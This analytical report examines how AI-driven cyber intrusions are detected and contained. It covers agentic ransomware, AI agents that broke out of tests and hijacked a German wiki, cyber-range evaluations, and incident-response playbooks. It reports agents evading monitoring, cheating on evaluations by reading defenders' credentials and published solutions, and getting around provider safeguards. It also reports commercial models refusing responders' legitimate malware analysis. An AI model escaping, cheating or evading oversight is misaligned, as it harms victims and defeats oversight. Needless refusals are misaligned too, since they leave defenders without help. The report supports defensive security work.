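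None of the passwords worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker had reached the industrial systems. The utility's partial success therefore came from prevention. Repeated failed logins are among the easier things for a SIEM to detect, but Dragos does not mention an alert or a response. Its analysts doubt the more dramatic accounts of AI attacks on infrastructure. They have not seen autonomous agents compromise and disrupt industrial systems in their investigations, and they think Claude contributed speed and knowledge that the attacker lacked.

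### JADEPUFFER

In late June 2026, an AI agent broke into a server running Langflow, a program for building AI applications, and used it to attack a company database on a separate server. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, calls this the first documented case of agentic ransomware. Sysdig, Clark's employer, recorded the agent's activity on the Langflow server. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records on the database server, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It never saved the encryption key, so paying the ransom would not have recovered the records.

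Clark does not say whether the database's owner received an alert or whether anyone tried to stop the agent. A ransom note would have revealed the attack eventually, but only after the damage. He also does not say when Sysdig noticed the agent. His references to "planted" text and to a file inside a "jail" suggest the Langflow server was a decoy. If so, it had no legitimate users, which gave Sysdig an unusually clear view of the intruder, and Sysdig's success is weak evidence about detection on an ordinary company's server.

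Clark's best evidence that the intruder was an agent is how it responded to a failed login. It created an administrator account, could not log in, and 31 seconds later sent a correction that addressed the actual fault. The code also contained plain-language explanations of what it was doing and why. Clark suggests that defenders could use such comments to detect an agent and judge the urgency of an alert. Attackers could presumably tell their agents to leave them out.

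Clark's description of the operation as driven "end-to-end" by a language model is more doubtful. *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) cites Aaron Walton of the security company Expel, who argues that a human was still directing the model. CyberScoop also reports that the agent did not accomplish every step. Clark acknowledges that he does not know where the agent got the database password and cannot see its instructions. A person may have supplied the password and the target.

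### Who noticed, and what stopped the intruder

The times in the table run from the start of the activity, or the earliest known incident, until somebody noticed.

| Case | First known to notice | Time to notice | What stopped it | Did the victim notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Anthropic | Not published | Anthropic banned the accounts; some network access may have remained | Not reported |
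| Russian group GTG-20006 | Unclear; security products flagged some malware | Not published | Anthropic disrupted its use of Claude | Some products did; staff response not reported |
| First three Claude test incidents | Anthropic | About three months | One agent lost access, one ran out of time and one stopped itself | Two did not; third unknown |
| Fourth Claude test incident | Anthropic | About seven months | The agent exhausted its computing allowance | Not reported |
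| AISI tests | AISI's security team | About three days | Staff contained it within an hour of discovery | Not reported; the attempts failed |
| German wiki | The wiki's administrator | Not published | Not reported | Yes, but deleting pages did not stop the agents |
| Mexican government bodies | Gambit | About two months | Unclear; the campaign may have ended before the bans | Unclear; two bodies dispute a breach |
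| Monterrey water utility | Gambit | Roughly three to eight weeks | Password guessing failed at the industrial gateway | Not reported |
| JADEPUFFER | Sysdig | Not published | Nothing reported | Not reported |

These accounts clearly describe only one person on the victims' side, the wiki's administrator, noticing the activity while it was under way. But the most common entry in the last column is "not reported", and some of the victims with that entry may have had alerts that nobody made public. The two organisations that Anthropic reached are the only victims in the table known to have missed an AI intruder completely.

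### What AI providers cannot see

Anthropic found more of these cases than anyone else, and its published case studies cover only a small part of its work. Between March 2025 and March 2026, it banned 832 accounts for hacking-related misuse, though many of the account holders may never have broken into anything.

Attackers can limit what any AI provider sees by splitting an operation between providers, as the Mexican attacker did, or by running an openly available model on private hardware. The victim and outside researchers could still find such an intruder, since Gambit and Sysdig both discovered their cases without relying on a provider's records.

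Attackers can also hide among a provider's legitimate customers. A French-speaking hacktivist spent a month using API keys (credentials that let a customer's software use an AI model) stolen from Anthropic's customers. The attacker targeted 42 organisations, got into at least 14, and mixed their own requests with those of the keys' owners. One of the criminals with suspected links to ShinyHunters used a victim's key for roughly three weeks. The owner of a stolen key may be better placed than the provider to notice, because the attacker's use should appear in the owner's usage records and on its bill.

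This kind of detection also requires the provider to examine what customers do. mbgsec (2025), a blogger who annotated the report on the 2025 campaign, objected to Anthropic's apparent freedom to read users' material. Companies with confidential work have the same concern, and some may choose a model they can run privately. An attacker could do the same to avoid the provider's monitoring.

### Which intrusions become public

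The public cases are a poor sample of AI-driven intrusions because they leave out those nobody discovered, which makes defences look better than they are. They probably also overrepresent careless attackers. Gambit found the Mexican attacker because that person had left conversations exposed online, and someone who kept them private might have escaped attention.

Security firms write about what their products and researchers caught. Sysdig, Dragos and Gambit all have something to sell, and a firm has little reason to publicise an intruder that its product missed at a customer's site. Claude appears in most of the cases above partly because Anthropic looks for misuse and publishes what it finds, so these cases don't show that attackers rarely use other models.

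AI developers also decide what to disclose about their own agents. OpenAI officials had known about the German wiki incident for weeks before Reuters reported it on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter). OpenAI confirmed the incident only afterwards, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). Once the incident was public, independent researchers searched for similar traces and found more affected websites, as Fortune (2026) reported five days later. Anthropic's review likewise began only after OpenAI's disclosure. The number of known cases therefore depends heavily on how hard people have looked.

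Successful defences may also be missing from the public record. A company that isolates one laptop after ten minutes has little to announce, and may never learn that the intruder was an AI agent. Suppose, using invented numbers, agents break into 100 companies. Sixty contain the intrusion early and tell nobody, 30 never notice, and an AI provider discovers and publicly reports the other ten. The public record would then contain ten cases, none detected by the victim, even though 60 companies had stopped the intruder. The true share of companies that stop the intruder could be far lower than 60%.

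## How do AI attackers fare in tests with and without defences?

The public cases leave out intrusions that nobody noticed and most of those that defenders stopped early. Tests avoid this gap because researchers launch every attack and record the failures too. Researchers can also repeat an attack with and without a defender. Many tests take place on a cyber range, a purpose-built test network, and until recently few of these networks had any defender.

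### Networks that nobody defends

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a range called The Last Ones. It imitates a small corporate network, with roughly twenty machines according to Resilient Cyber's *The AI Cyber Capability Curve*. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that it would take people 20 hours. The AI agent starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover breaking in.

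AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 came second with an average of 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score. It failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

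The results improved within weeks. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. With only ten attempts each, chance could easily explain the difference between the two models on The Last Ones. The first success on Cooling Tower is clearer evidence of progress.

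AISI's ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and the agent is not penalised for actions that would set off alerts. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks by itself once it has access, but says it cannot tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

The missing penalty could matter a great deal in an attack this long. If each of the 32 steps had an independent 5% chance of setting off an alert that ended the attack, only 0.95^32, or about 19%, of otherwise successful attacks would reach the end, and a success rate of six in ten would fall to about 12%. With a 1% chance per step, it would fall only to about 43%. These per-step chances are invented, and the real ones would depend on the network's sensors and on how the agent behaved when an alert could end the attack. The Last Ones measures neither.

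AISI has wanted to test agents against defences for some time, but none of the publications it listed up to 26 October reports results from a defended range. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, described plans for ranges with realistic defensive tools and said he would probably first check an agent's ability to avoid being caught by monitoring. In April 2026, AISI said its future work would use defended ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. It tried out a new range in July, in the tests that led to the incident described earlier, but AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) does not mention defenders on it.

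### Real networks where nobody fights back

A working network has real users, real sensors and years of accumulated mistakes, which are hard to imitate on a test range. For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had AI agents and ten human professionals look for security weaknesses, with permission, in a large university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. They all started with an ordinary student's level of access.

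The researchers' own system, ARTEMIS, directs a team of AI agents that can work in parallel. In ten hours, its better version submitted 11 findings, nine of them valid, and outranked nine of the ten professionals. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional. Other agents did much worse. Claude Code refused the task, and OpenAI's Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes.

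The participants' scores depended on what they found:

score = sum over all findings of (technical complexity + severity)

A critical weakness earned eight points for severity and a low-severity one earned two. Setting off an alert was not penalised, so neither the agents nor the people had any reason to avoid detection. To prevent accidents, a member of the university's IT department watched the logs during the agents' tests, and a researcher watched the agents and could end the session. Lin and colleagues did not score whether the university's sensors detected anything. The university requires EDR, intrusion detection and central logging only on moderate- and high-risk systems, so some of the 8,000 machines may have had none of these.

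The study is good evidence that agents can cheaply find real weaknesses on a network that wasn't built for the test. It doesn't show whether a SOC that didn't know about the test would have caught the agents. An agent that scans thousands of machines may set off many alerts, as the intruder at the supercomputing centre did in 2021.

AISI came closer to answering this when it attacked its own cloud research platform. Its July 2026 paper, *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, describes a two-week exercise on a staging copy of the platform, used for testing changes. The copy had exactly the same defences and detection systems as the production version. In one part of the exercise, an autonomous agent started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information that researchers should not be able to read.

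The agent succeeded after finding a setup mistake that let it raise its own privileges. AISI describes a five-step route from an ordinary account to other users' work and data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the route using less than £150 in tokens.

One of AISI's two monitoring systems, a basic commercial alerting system, flagged none of the agent's activity as a security event. The other, a more advanced system that scans the cloud environment and has a small sensor on each machine, flagged unexpected traffic and repeated attempts to take on other accounts' permissions. A company with only the basic system could therefore have believed it was monitoring its cloud but received no warning.

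Even the advanced system's result is hard to turn into a detection rate. AISI writes that the system caught "some of the aggressive behaviour", but does not say whether this included any of the five steps or how soon the alerts came. AISI had ordered the attack and reports no attempt to stop it. A staging copy also probably has less everyday activity than a production system, which would make unusual traffic easier to spot.

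### An automated attacker against Microsoft Defender

In the June 2026 trials described earlier, Prinos and Brush tested NodeZero against Microsoft Defender XDR, the kind of security product that many companies buy. Their employer, Horizon3.ai, sells NodeZero and could benefit from results that make defences look weak.

The laboratory had seven Windows machines and one Linux machine, with accounts split among three Active Directory domains. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, and each domain is a group administered separately. NodeZero started with a set of credentials and had to steal others to move between domains. Its route varied between runs. Prinos and Brush leave open whether their findings apply to attackers built on language models, so NodeZero may behave quite differently from the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

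The study was mainly about how to evaluate AI agents that configure defences. After each attack, either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a smaller security model from Cisco read the results and chose which optional Defender rules to switch on. NodeZero then attacked again. In six of the eight trials, the models ended up with the same three rules, which covered credential theft and remote commands.

Those choices made little difference to the number of blocked actions. Defender recorded 4,758 blocks over the 16 attacks that followed a model's choice. The optional rules the models added accounted for 51 of them, about 1%, and Microsoft's built-in automatic response for the other 4,707. The rules' true share may be higher because Defender has an hourly limit on reporting them, but the automatic response apparently still blocked far more actions.

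Nearly all of Defender's automatic blocks restricted a single user account, the first one that NodeZero took over. Defender did not contain the other accounts NodeZero used, including administrator accounts, so the hundreds of blocks may have achieved little and do not show that Defender stopped the attack. Prinos and Brush count blocked actions but do not report how often NodeZero would have reached a real attacker's goal.

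Defender did best in the early trials described earlier, when its automatic response left almost no attack activity in several consecutive runs. The researchers couldn't use those runs because they needed a record of what NodeZero did. They began a full cleanup between runs only after four of the eight trials, clearing old alerts, releasing isolated machines and resetting each machine's risk score. The published numbers for the last four trials therefore show how Defender performed after the researchers had cleared much of the information that marked machines as suspicious.

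The early trials are only partly encouraging for defenders, because alerts from previous attacks had made Defender more aggressive. A company that had already caught an intruder might get similar protection against a second attempt, but not against an intruder who succeeded the first time. Prinos and Brush also do not say how many early runs failed or how far NodeZero got in them.

The laboratory also differed from a real company in two other ways. The researchers switched off Defender's cloud-based protection because Microsoft can change it at any time, making runs harder to compare. This probably weakened the defence. No employees were at work, so NodeZero had no ordinary activity to hide in, and Defender could isolate a machine without interrupting anyone.

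### AI agents on both sides

Several research groups have put a second AI agent on the network to defend it. *ZERO-APT* (2026), one of these projects, argues that researchers have tested existing AI attackers only on targets that neither detect nor respond to them, and it offers a defender with three levels of difficulty.

The middle level in *ZERO-APT* represents "a routine enterprise SOC", with four signature rules and a language model that reviews suspicious events. Its logs contain no background noise, although separating attacks from harmless activity is a large part of a real SOC's work. The paper adds noise only at the easiest level, where the defender has no signature rules. A good result at the middle level would therefore be weak evidence about false positives.

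The most detailed results come from Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. Some of them work for Alias Robotics, which makes one of the defending models, and others for CYBER RANGES, which supplied two of the test networks. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that a company can run on its own machines.

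#### Winning by closing the doors

The simpler tests used two networks from an open-source platform, and each session lasted an hour. The attacker tried to collect flags, pieces of text the researchers had placed on the machines. Without a defender, it collected all six flags on a six-machine network and 20 of 30 on a 30-machine network.

One defender on a single important machine helped only a little. The attacker still got four flags on the small network and between 18 and 21 on the large one, usually because it found another machine with the same weakness. When every machine had a defender, or one defender controlled them all, the attacker got no flags against either defending model.

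The defenders did this mainly through prevention. On the small network, a central defender tightened settings on all six machines within three minutes. With no defender, the attacker had needed 29 minutes to get its first flag. On the large network, the defenders set every machine's firewall to reject connections by default, which made all the servers unreachable.

This would be a poor result for a company that needs its servers. The scoring counts only flags, so a defender is not penalised for locking out customers and employees along with the intruder. One of the single-machine defenders locked itself out. A real security team also has far less freedom to change settings on every machine within minutes.

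#### Harder networks

The two networks from CYBER RANGES were more complex and came with SIEM and endpoint monitoring software. The defender had administrator credentials for every machine and a map of the network, and it started 30 minutes before the attacker. *Synthetic APTs* (2026), which uses an AI defender to study attacks in the style of five known hacking groups, gives its defender the same head start. A real company usually knows its network better than an intruder does, but it seldom has 30 minutes' warning of an attack.

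| Network | Defender | What the attacker achieved | Time to detect | Time from detection to containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | None | 11 of 13 machines in 4 h 11 min | – | – |
| Technology company | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 machines in 12 h 9 min | About 2 h | Never contained |
| Technology company | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 machines in 4 h 45 min | About 20 min | Never contained |
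| Hospital group and government agency | None | 16 machines in about 48 h, over several sessions | – | – |
| Hospital group and government agency | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 15 machines in 6 h 53 min | 32 min | 16 min |
| Hospital group and government agency | alias2-mini | 0 of 15 machines in 4 h 39 min | Never detected | Never contained |

On the technology company's network, the Opus defender changed every domain password and blocked the address the attacker was using, but it left the default passwords on the monitoring software (the SIEM). The attacker logged in to the SIEM, searched its logs and found one of the new administrator passwords, because the SIEM had recorded the command that set it.

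This defender detected the attacker but failed to contain it. The attacker copied the password data for the whole domain about four and a half hours into the exercise, roughly two hours or more after the defender first detected it. A company whose intruder has that data is in serious trouble however long the rest of the attack takes, so Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues give the defender too much credit when they write that it tripled the time the attacker needed.

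The alias2-mini defender noticed the attacker much sooner, after about 20 minutes, but achieved even less because it spent the extra time on the wrong actions. It changed no domain passwords, and after four hours it locked itself out of its own machine.

On the second network, the Opus defender tightened the firewalls before the attacker arrived, recognised the attack from 4,157 SIEM alerts and blocked the attacker's address on two firewalls and three mail servers. The attacker spent the next six hours trying to get around the block. The alias2-mini defender never noticed the attack on the same network, but strong passwords and limits on repeated logins kept the attacker out. The two defenders would have looked equally good if the researchers had recorded only the outcome.

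The comparison with the undefended network is weaker than it looks. The attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take over that network, and its first session of a little over four hours gave it only three machines. The defended runs each lasted less than seven hours, so the shorter time may explain some of the difference between 16 machines and none. Each defender was also run only once on each network, and the attacker's results varied a lot even without a defender.

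The paper's headline claim that defenders reduced the attacker's success to between 0% and 55% leaves out several of its results, including the flags the attacker took despite a single defender and the run in which alias2-mini lost 11 of 13 machines.

#### Knowing the network

*Blue wins if we cheat (and that's fair)* (Khanna, 2026) describes a contest between an attacking agent and a defending agent on an Active Directory network. In the first round, the defender had general security knowledge and access to event logs, and it lost badly. For the second round, Khanna's team gave the defender an inventory of machines, a list of legitimate service accounts, a map of the most valuable systems and the detection rules already in the SIEM. The defender won that round against the same attacker, which began from the same starting point.

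Khanna concludes that AI defenders lose because they lack information about the network, not because the models are weak. This makes sense for triage, since neither an analyst nor an agent can tell whether a new request to a database is suspicious without knowing which service accounts normally read it. But the published description of the contest gives no times or scores, and according to it, the defender sometimes reported attacks that had not happened.

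In Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' technology-company test, the defender had similar advantages, including complete documentation of the network, and still lost. Knowing the network can help a defender recognise an attack, but the defender also has to act on the right accounts and machines before the intruder does.

#### Detecting without responding

Dreadnode, a security company, built Ares, a system with teams of attacking and defending agents. The defenders read Windows event logs and try to reconstruct the attack, and the software marks their answers against a record of what the attackers did. Using this record avoids a common problem with tests of AI attackers, that nobody can write the correct answers in advance if the attacker keeps choosing new routes. Prinos and Brush count Ares among the work closest to theirs.

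The first defending agents failed for practical reasons. Two or three broad log searches could produce more text than the model could process at once. The agents also tended to stop investigating after finding one compromised account. A large model could take two or three minutes to answer, and by then the attackers had moved on.

Dreadnode then let the defenders rewrite their own instructions and tools over six rounds. Their average score on attacks not used in those rounds rose from 54% to 72%. Their accuracy in reconstructing the order of events rose from 20% to 68%, mostly because they started predicting the attacker's next move.

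In one demonstration, the attackers took 175 actions in 34 minutes and the defenders detected 91% of them. That rate is less reassuring than it sounds, because some actions matter more than others. The attackers obtained three credentials by reading them where they had been left exposed. The defenders noticed activity connected with two of them, but did not recognise either as credential theft. Some alerts arrived after the attack was over. The defenders can only recommend a response, so even a prompt and correct recommendation would not have stopped the attackers.

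### What a real company can learn from the tests

| Test | Did it measure detection? | Did anyone respond? | Did the attacker have a reason to be quiet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's The Last Ones | No | No | No |
| University network (Lin and colleagues) | No | Staff watched only to prevent accidents | No |
| AISI's cloud platform | Yes, but without times | Not reported | Not reported |
| NodeZero against Defender (Prinos and Brush) | Yes | Defender did, automatically | Defender could block it, but no instruction to be quiet is reported |
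| CYBER RANGES networks (Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues) | Yes | AI defenders did | Yes |
| Dreadnode's Ares | Yes | No | Not reported |
| Active Directory contest (Khanna) | Yes, but without published figures | Not reported | Not reported |

None of these tests combines a capable language-model agent, a leading commercial security product and a human SOC that doesn't know an attack is coming. Prinos and Brush used a leading commercial product, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used a capable agent. A company cannot combine the two results to estimate how well its own defences would work.

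Noisy attacks are probably the largest source of error in these tests. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues told their attacker to move slowly, blend in with normal traffic and hide its traces, but it still scanned and guessed passwords so often that it set off thousands of alerts. They acknowledge that their results probably overestimate how well defenders detect attacks. It is unclear whether the agent could not be quiet or just followed the instruction badly. Real attackers have strong reasons to make their agents quieter, and the Russian group GTG-20006 was already using agents to check whether security products detected its malware.

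The test networks also produced too few alerts from harmless activity. A defender that receives 4,157 alerts in half an hour has an easy decision when almost all of them come from the attacker. On most days at the supercomputing centre described earlier, none of the thousands of alerts came from a successful attack. A defender that performs well on a test range could fail there by investigating too many harmless events, or by cutting off legitimate users in response to them.

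AI attackers can also spoil a test by cheating. In an early experiment by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the attacker and defender shared a machine. The attacker read the defender's instructions, found administrator credentials in them and used these to get past the defences. The researchers then moved the two agents to separate machines. On another range, the attacker looked up published solutions. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A high score may therefore reflect a poorly isolated test, though an agent that finds and uses anything left exposed is also behaving much as a real intruder would.

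The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* similarly warns that artificial test environments give a limited understanding of how AI performs in real use. The tests can still compare defences under the same conditions, and some of their findings should apply to ordinary companies. On the CYBER RANGES networks, the attackers relied almost entirely on default passwords, reused passwords and credentials found in files or logs. In three of four experiments, they used the network's own monitoring software (SIEM) against it. A company can change its SIEM's factory password and stop the SIEM from recording new passwords even if it can't predict how stealthy the next AI intruder will be.

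A company would need a different kind of test to find out whether its SOC would catch such an intruder. It could hire specialists to direct an AI agent against its working network, with strict limits on what the agent may touch, and tell only a few managers about the test. The attacker would lose points for every alert that led to a response, and the defenders would lose points for every employee they wrongly cut off. The company would need to run the test several times because both AI attackers and automatic defences vary so much between runs.

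## Can incident response keep up with an AI intruder?

A company that detects an AI intruder still has to cut it off. Most companies leave that to people working through a playbook, and the intruder keeps its access while they read, decide what to do and ask for approval. Some of those delays improve decisions, but a company can remove the ones that don't before an attack.

### Where a playbook waits for a person

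The current NIST guidance on incident response, by Nelson and colleagues, dates from April 2025, before the AI-run intrusions described above. It does not contain a ready-made playbook, because the details change too often and differ too much between organisations. Instead it lists what a response should achieve, and each company writes its own steps. For an alert like the one about the payroll clerk's laptop, a playbook based on the guidance would run roughly like this:

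| Step | What a person does | Can the company remove the wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Opens the alert | Mostly, by paging someone for severe alerts |
| Validation | Checks that something is wrong, for example by ringing the clerk | Only where the software is very reliable |
| Declaration | Decides whether the facts meet the company's definition of an incident | Yes, with clear written criteria |
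| Priority and strategy | Ranks the incident against others and chooses between cutting off the intruder and watching it | Partly |
| Approval | Gets a manager's consent to a high-impact step | Yes, by giving responders the authority in advance |
| Containment | Selects an action and carries it out | Yes, for actions chosen beforehand |
| Scoping | Searches other machines and accounts for the same intruder | Partly, because software can search but may misjudge what it finds |
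| Recovery | Approves rebuilt systems and returns them to use | No, but an intruder who is fully cut off gains little from the delay |

An agent can exploit the first six waits just by being fast. Waiting in a queue or for a signature is the most wasteful, because nobody learns anything about the intrusion in the meantime. In the earlier example, the night shift took 65 minutes from alert to containment, and the analyst spent only 20 of those minutes investigating.

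An intruder's speed also makes it harder to determine how far an incident has spread. Nelson and colleagues call estimating an incident's size one of the most challenging parts of a response, and warn that a superficial search can let the intrusion continue indefinitely on machines nobody checked. If the intruder is still spreading, even a careful list of affected machines may be out of date by the time responders finish it. They therefore have good reason to contain the known part of the intrusion before completing the search.

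The guidance does not require a person at every step. It recommends that detection tools automatically report incidents they have confirmed. It also suggests letting security software contain some attacks by itself, and authorising outside providers, such as a cloud company, to contain certain attacks for the customer. Responders should always be able to act manually as well. Everyone with a role in the response should already have the authority to perform it, so a company that makes an analyst wake a manager before isolating a laptop is adding a delay the guidance does not call for.

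Playbooks may also contain hidden assumptions about the attacker. A SANS Institute commentary on the Hugging Face intrusion lists three: that the attacker pauses between phases, tires of failed attempts, and leaves real evidence. Its writer helped write a post-mortem of the incident and asks readers to discount his enthusiasm for it. The third assumption gets the least attention, although it caused considerable trouble during the investigation.

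### What automatic containment stops

Isolating a machine means cutting its network connections, usually leaving only a link to the security team, so that an intruder can no longer send it commands or use it to reach other machines. But isolation does not affect passwords and keys the intruder has already copied elsewhere, and it is inadequate when the intruder controls more machines than the security software has detected. On the Saturday evening of the Hugging Face intrusion, according to noze, the agents built a self-restarting fleet across eleven servers.

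Suspending an account stops anyone from logging in with it, and many systems end its open sessions too. This works well against an intruder with a single stolen password. But in the laboratory trials described earlier, Defender mostly restricted only the first account that NodeZero took over. Suspending an account that a program uses may also stop every service that depends on that program.

The third common action is to revoke tokens. A token is a temporary pass that a login server issues after checking a password or other proof of identity. Revoking it should force the holder to log in again. But some services check only the token's digital signature and expiry time, so they keep accepting a revoked token until it expires.

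All three actions assume that the intruder cannot create new credentials. The agents at Hugging Face could, because they had stolen a signing key. Limiting each token to a single service would not have solved this because, as trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* explains, whoever holds the key can issue a token for every service that accepts its signatures. The company has to replace the key and make its services reject everything signed with the old one. That also cancels the legitimate tokens, so employees and programs across the company may have to log in again at once.

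A company can make such a key harder to steal by keeping it in a service that signs tokens on request and never releases the key. But trackr.live notes that an intruder who can send the service unlimited requests does not need the key, so it recommends checking the contents of each request before signing.

Responders seldom know every credential an intruder holds. Hugging Face replaced the credentials it knew were affected, then began replacing others as a precaution. It also rebuilt the compromised servers. According to the SANS Institute, the company rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure because responders could not distinguish the benchmark code that the agents had scattered around from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence.

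The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists mass replacement of credentials and replacing infrastructure instead of repairing it among the measures that worked. Both can succeed even if responders don't know everything the intruder did. They are far too disruptive to start automatically after one alert, so automatic containment mainly gives people time to organise them.

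### The cost of being wrong

A company that shuts down a system over a false positive loses business for nothing. If it waits and the alert is real, the intruder has more time to do damage. The better choice depends on the chance that the alert is real (*p*), the cost of a needless shutdown (*D*), and the extra damage an intruder would do while staff investigate (*L*).

If the alert is real, the company will have to shut down the system in any case, so the shutdown is wasted only if the alert is false. Acting immediately therefore has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *D*, and waiting has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Acting immediately is cheaper when

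*p* > *D* / (*D* + *L*)

The amounts below are invented. The fast intruder does ten times as much damage as the slow one during the same investigation.

| System and intruder | Cost of a needless shutdown | Extra damage while staff investigate | Shut down first if the chance of a real attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's laptop, slow intruder | $200 | $5,000 | 4% |
| Clerk's laptop, fast intruder | $200 | $50,000 | 0.4% |
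| Payment system, slow intruder | $40,000 | $20,000 | 67% |
| Payment system, fast intruder | $40,000 | $200,000 | 17% |

Even a fairly doubtful alert justifies isolating the laptop, because the clerk can have it back in the morning. For the payment system, the fast intruder lowers the confidence required for a shutdown from two thirds to one sixth, but that does not justify shutting down at every alert. If an alert has a 5% chance of being real, shutting down immediately has an expected cost of $38,000, against $10,000 for waiting.

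Suppose the company could instead block only the payment system's unusual outgoing connections and keep taking payments, at a cost of $2,000 if the alert was false. If that stopped the same damage, the required confidence would fall to about 1%. Companies therefore benefit from preparing several containment steps for each important system, starting with ones they can easily reverse.

The security team needs the system owners' help to estimate *D*. Nelson and colleagues note that owners may have valuable insight into priorities, and recommend weighing operational and safety risks as well as cybersecurity risks. In a hospital, for example, an unnecessary shutdown could harm patients. The owners should set these priorities before an attack, because an analyst who has to find the owners during one loses the time that automation was supposed to save.

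An intruder could also provoke a shutdown on purpose. If a few failed logins suspend an account, anyone who knows the account's name can lock out its owner. An agent could do this to hundreds of accounts, so a company needs limits on how much its security software may shut down without a person's approval.

### When commercial models refused to help

Hugging Face's responders first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models. They had to send the models large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. noze identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable and says their safeguards treated analysing an exploit the same as launching one.

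The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run privately. Hugging Face ran it on its own machines to reconstruct the timeline, extract indicators of compromise, list the credentials the agents had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. Schneier on Security quotes Hugging Face as saying the model also deciphered most of the data the agents had scrambled.

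Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Nobody has checked this estimate with a comparison, but it is plausible for work that is mostly reading and decoding thousands of records. The company published its full timeline two weeks after the last recorded action, so the time saved was probably in the first analysis. The faster analysis could not have shortened the weekend when the attack went unnoticed, because it began only after staff had recognised the attack. It helped containment by showing responders sooner which credentials to replace.

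#### Why a provider might refuse

A provider cannot easily tell whether a user is a responder or an attacker, because malicious code looks the same from either. It also cannot rely on the user's explanation, since attackers would use any plausible story that got a model to help them. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude that it was running defensive tests.

Providers also had political reasons to be strict that summer. Forlini reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026) that in June the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after hearing that someone had got around Fable's safeguards on hacking tasks. It also initially asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could offer assurances about its safeguards.

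Critics thought the refusals showed that these restrictions had gone too far. David Sacks, formerly the administration's chief adviser on AI, argued that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese models perform without difficulty. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that responders cannot have their tools refuse to examine malicious code, or have their accounts flagged, in the middle of an incident. Delangue has a commercial interest in this argument because his business is built around open models. Bianco (2026) makes a similar complaint for Cisco's threat researchers in *The safety penalty*, arguing that increasingly restrictive models hamper responders, who should therefore have AI that they control.

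Sacks's argument is strongest if freely available models are about as capable as commercial ones. Forlini cites a report that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. If that report is right, refusing this kind of work delays responders and barely hinders an attacker, who can download GLM-5.2 too. The argument is much weaker for a provider's most capable models if they can do things that no open model can.

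The incident is also poor evidence about whether safeguards stop attackers, because OpenAI had switched the model's safeguards off for its own test. Hugging Face initially suspected that the intruder used either an open-weight model or a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

#### Preparing a second model

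Providers could avoid some of these refusals by verifying defenders in advance. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on 21 October 2026, calls for putting advanced AI into defenders' hands before strong hacking abilities become widely available. But this is a policy proposal, and when an attack happens, a responder needs access that already works for the account and the kind of data involved.

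The SANS Institute argues that asking a provider for an exception is no substitute for a model the company has already tested. noze recommends naming the backup model in the incident response plan. Running that model privately also keeps the attack data, and any stolen credentials in it, on the company's own machines, an advantage Hugging Face noticed only after it had switched. A small company that lacks the hardware or staff for this could instead ask its outside response firm which model it uses and whether that model accepts real attack data.

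### What AI gets wrong in a SOC

Nelson and colleagues advise companies to filter security events automatically because there are too many for people to read. Hugging Face's AI-assisted system connected the signals of the attack, which is often considered the difficult part, but the alert's severity was then set too low. It is unclear whether the language model or a conventional rule made that error. The company's faster paging for high-severity signals helps only if the system rates them correctly.

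Its disclosure also gives no error rates for the triage system. A model that dismisses 99% of alerts saves analysts a lot of work, but it may also dismiss the important one. A company can check for this by having analysts review a random sample of the dismissed alerts. The review takes up some of the time the model saved, and a small sample would probably miss an error that happens only once a month.

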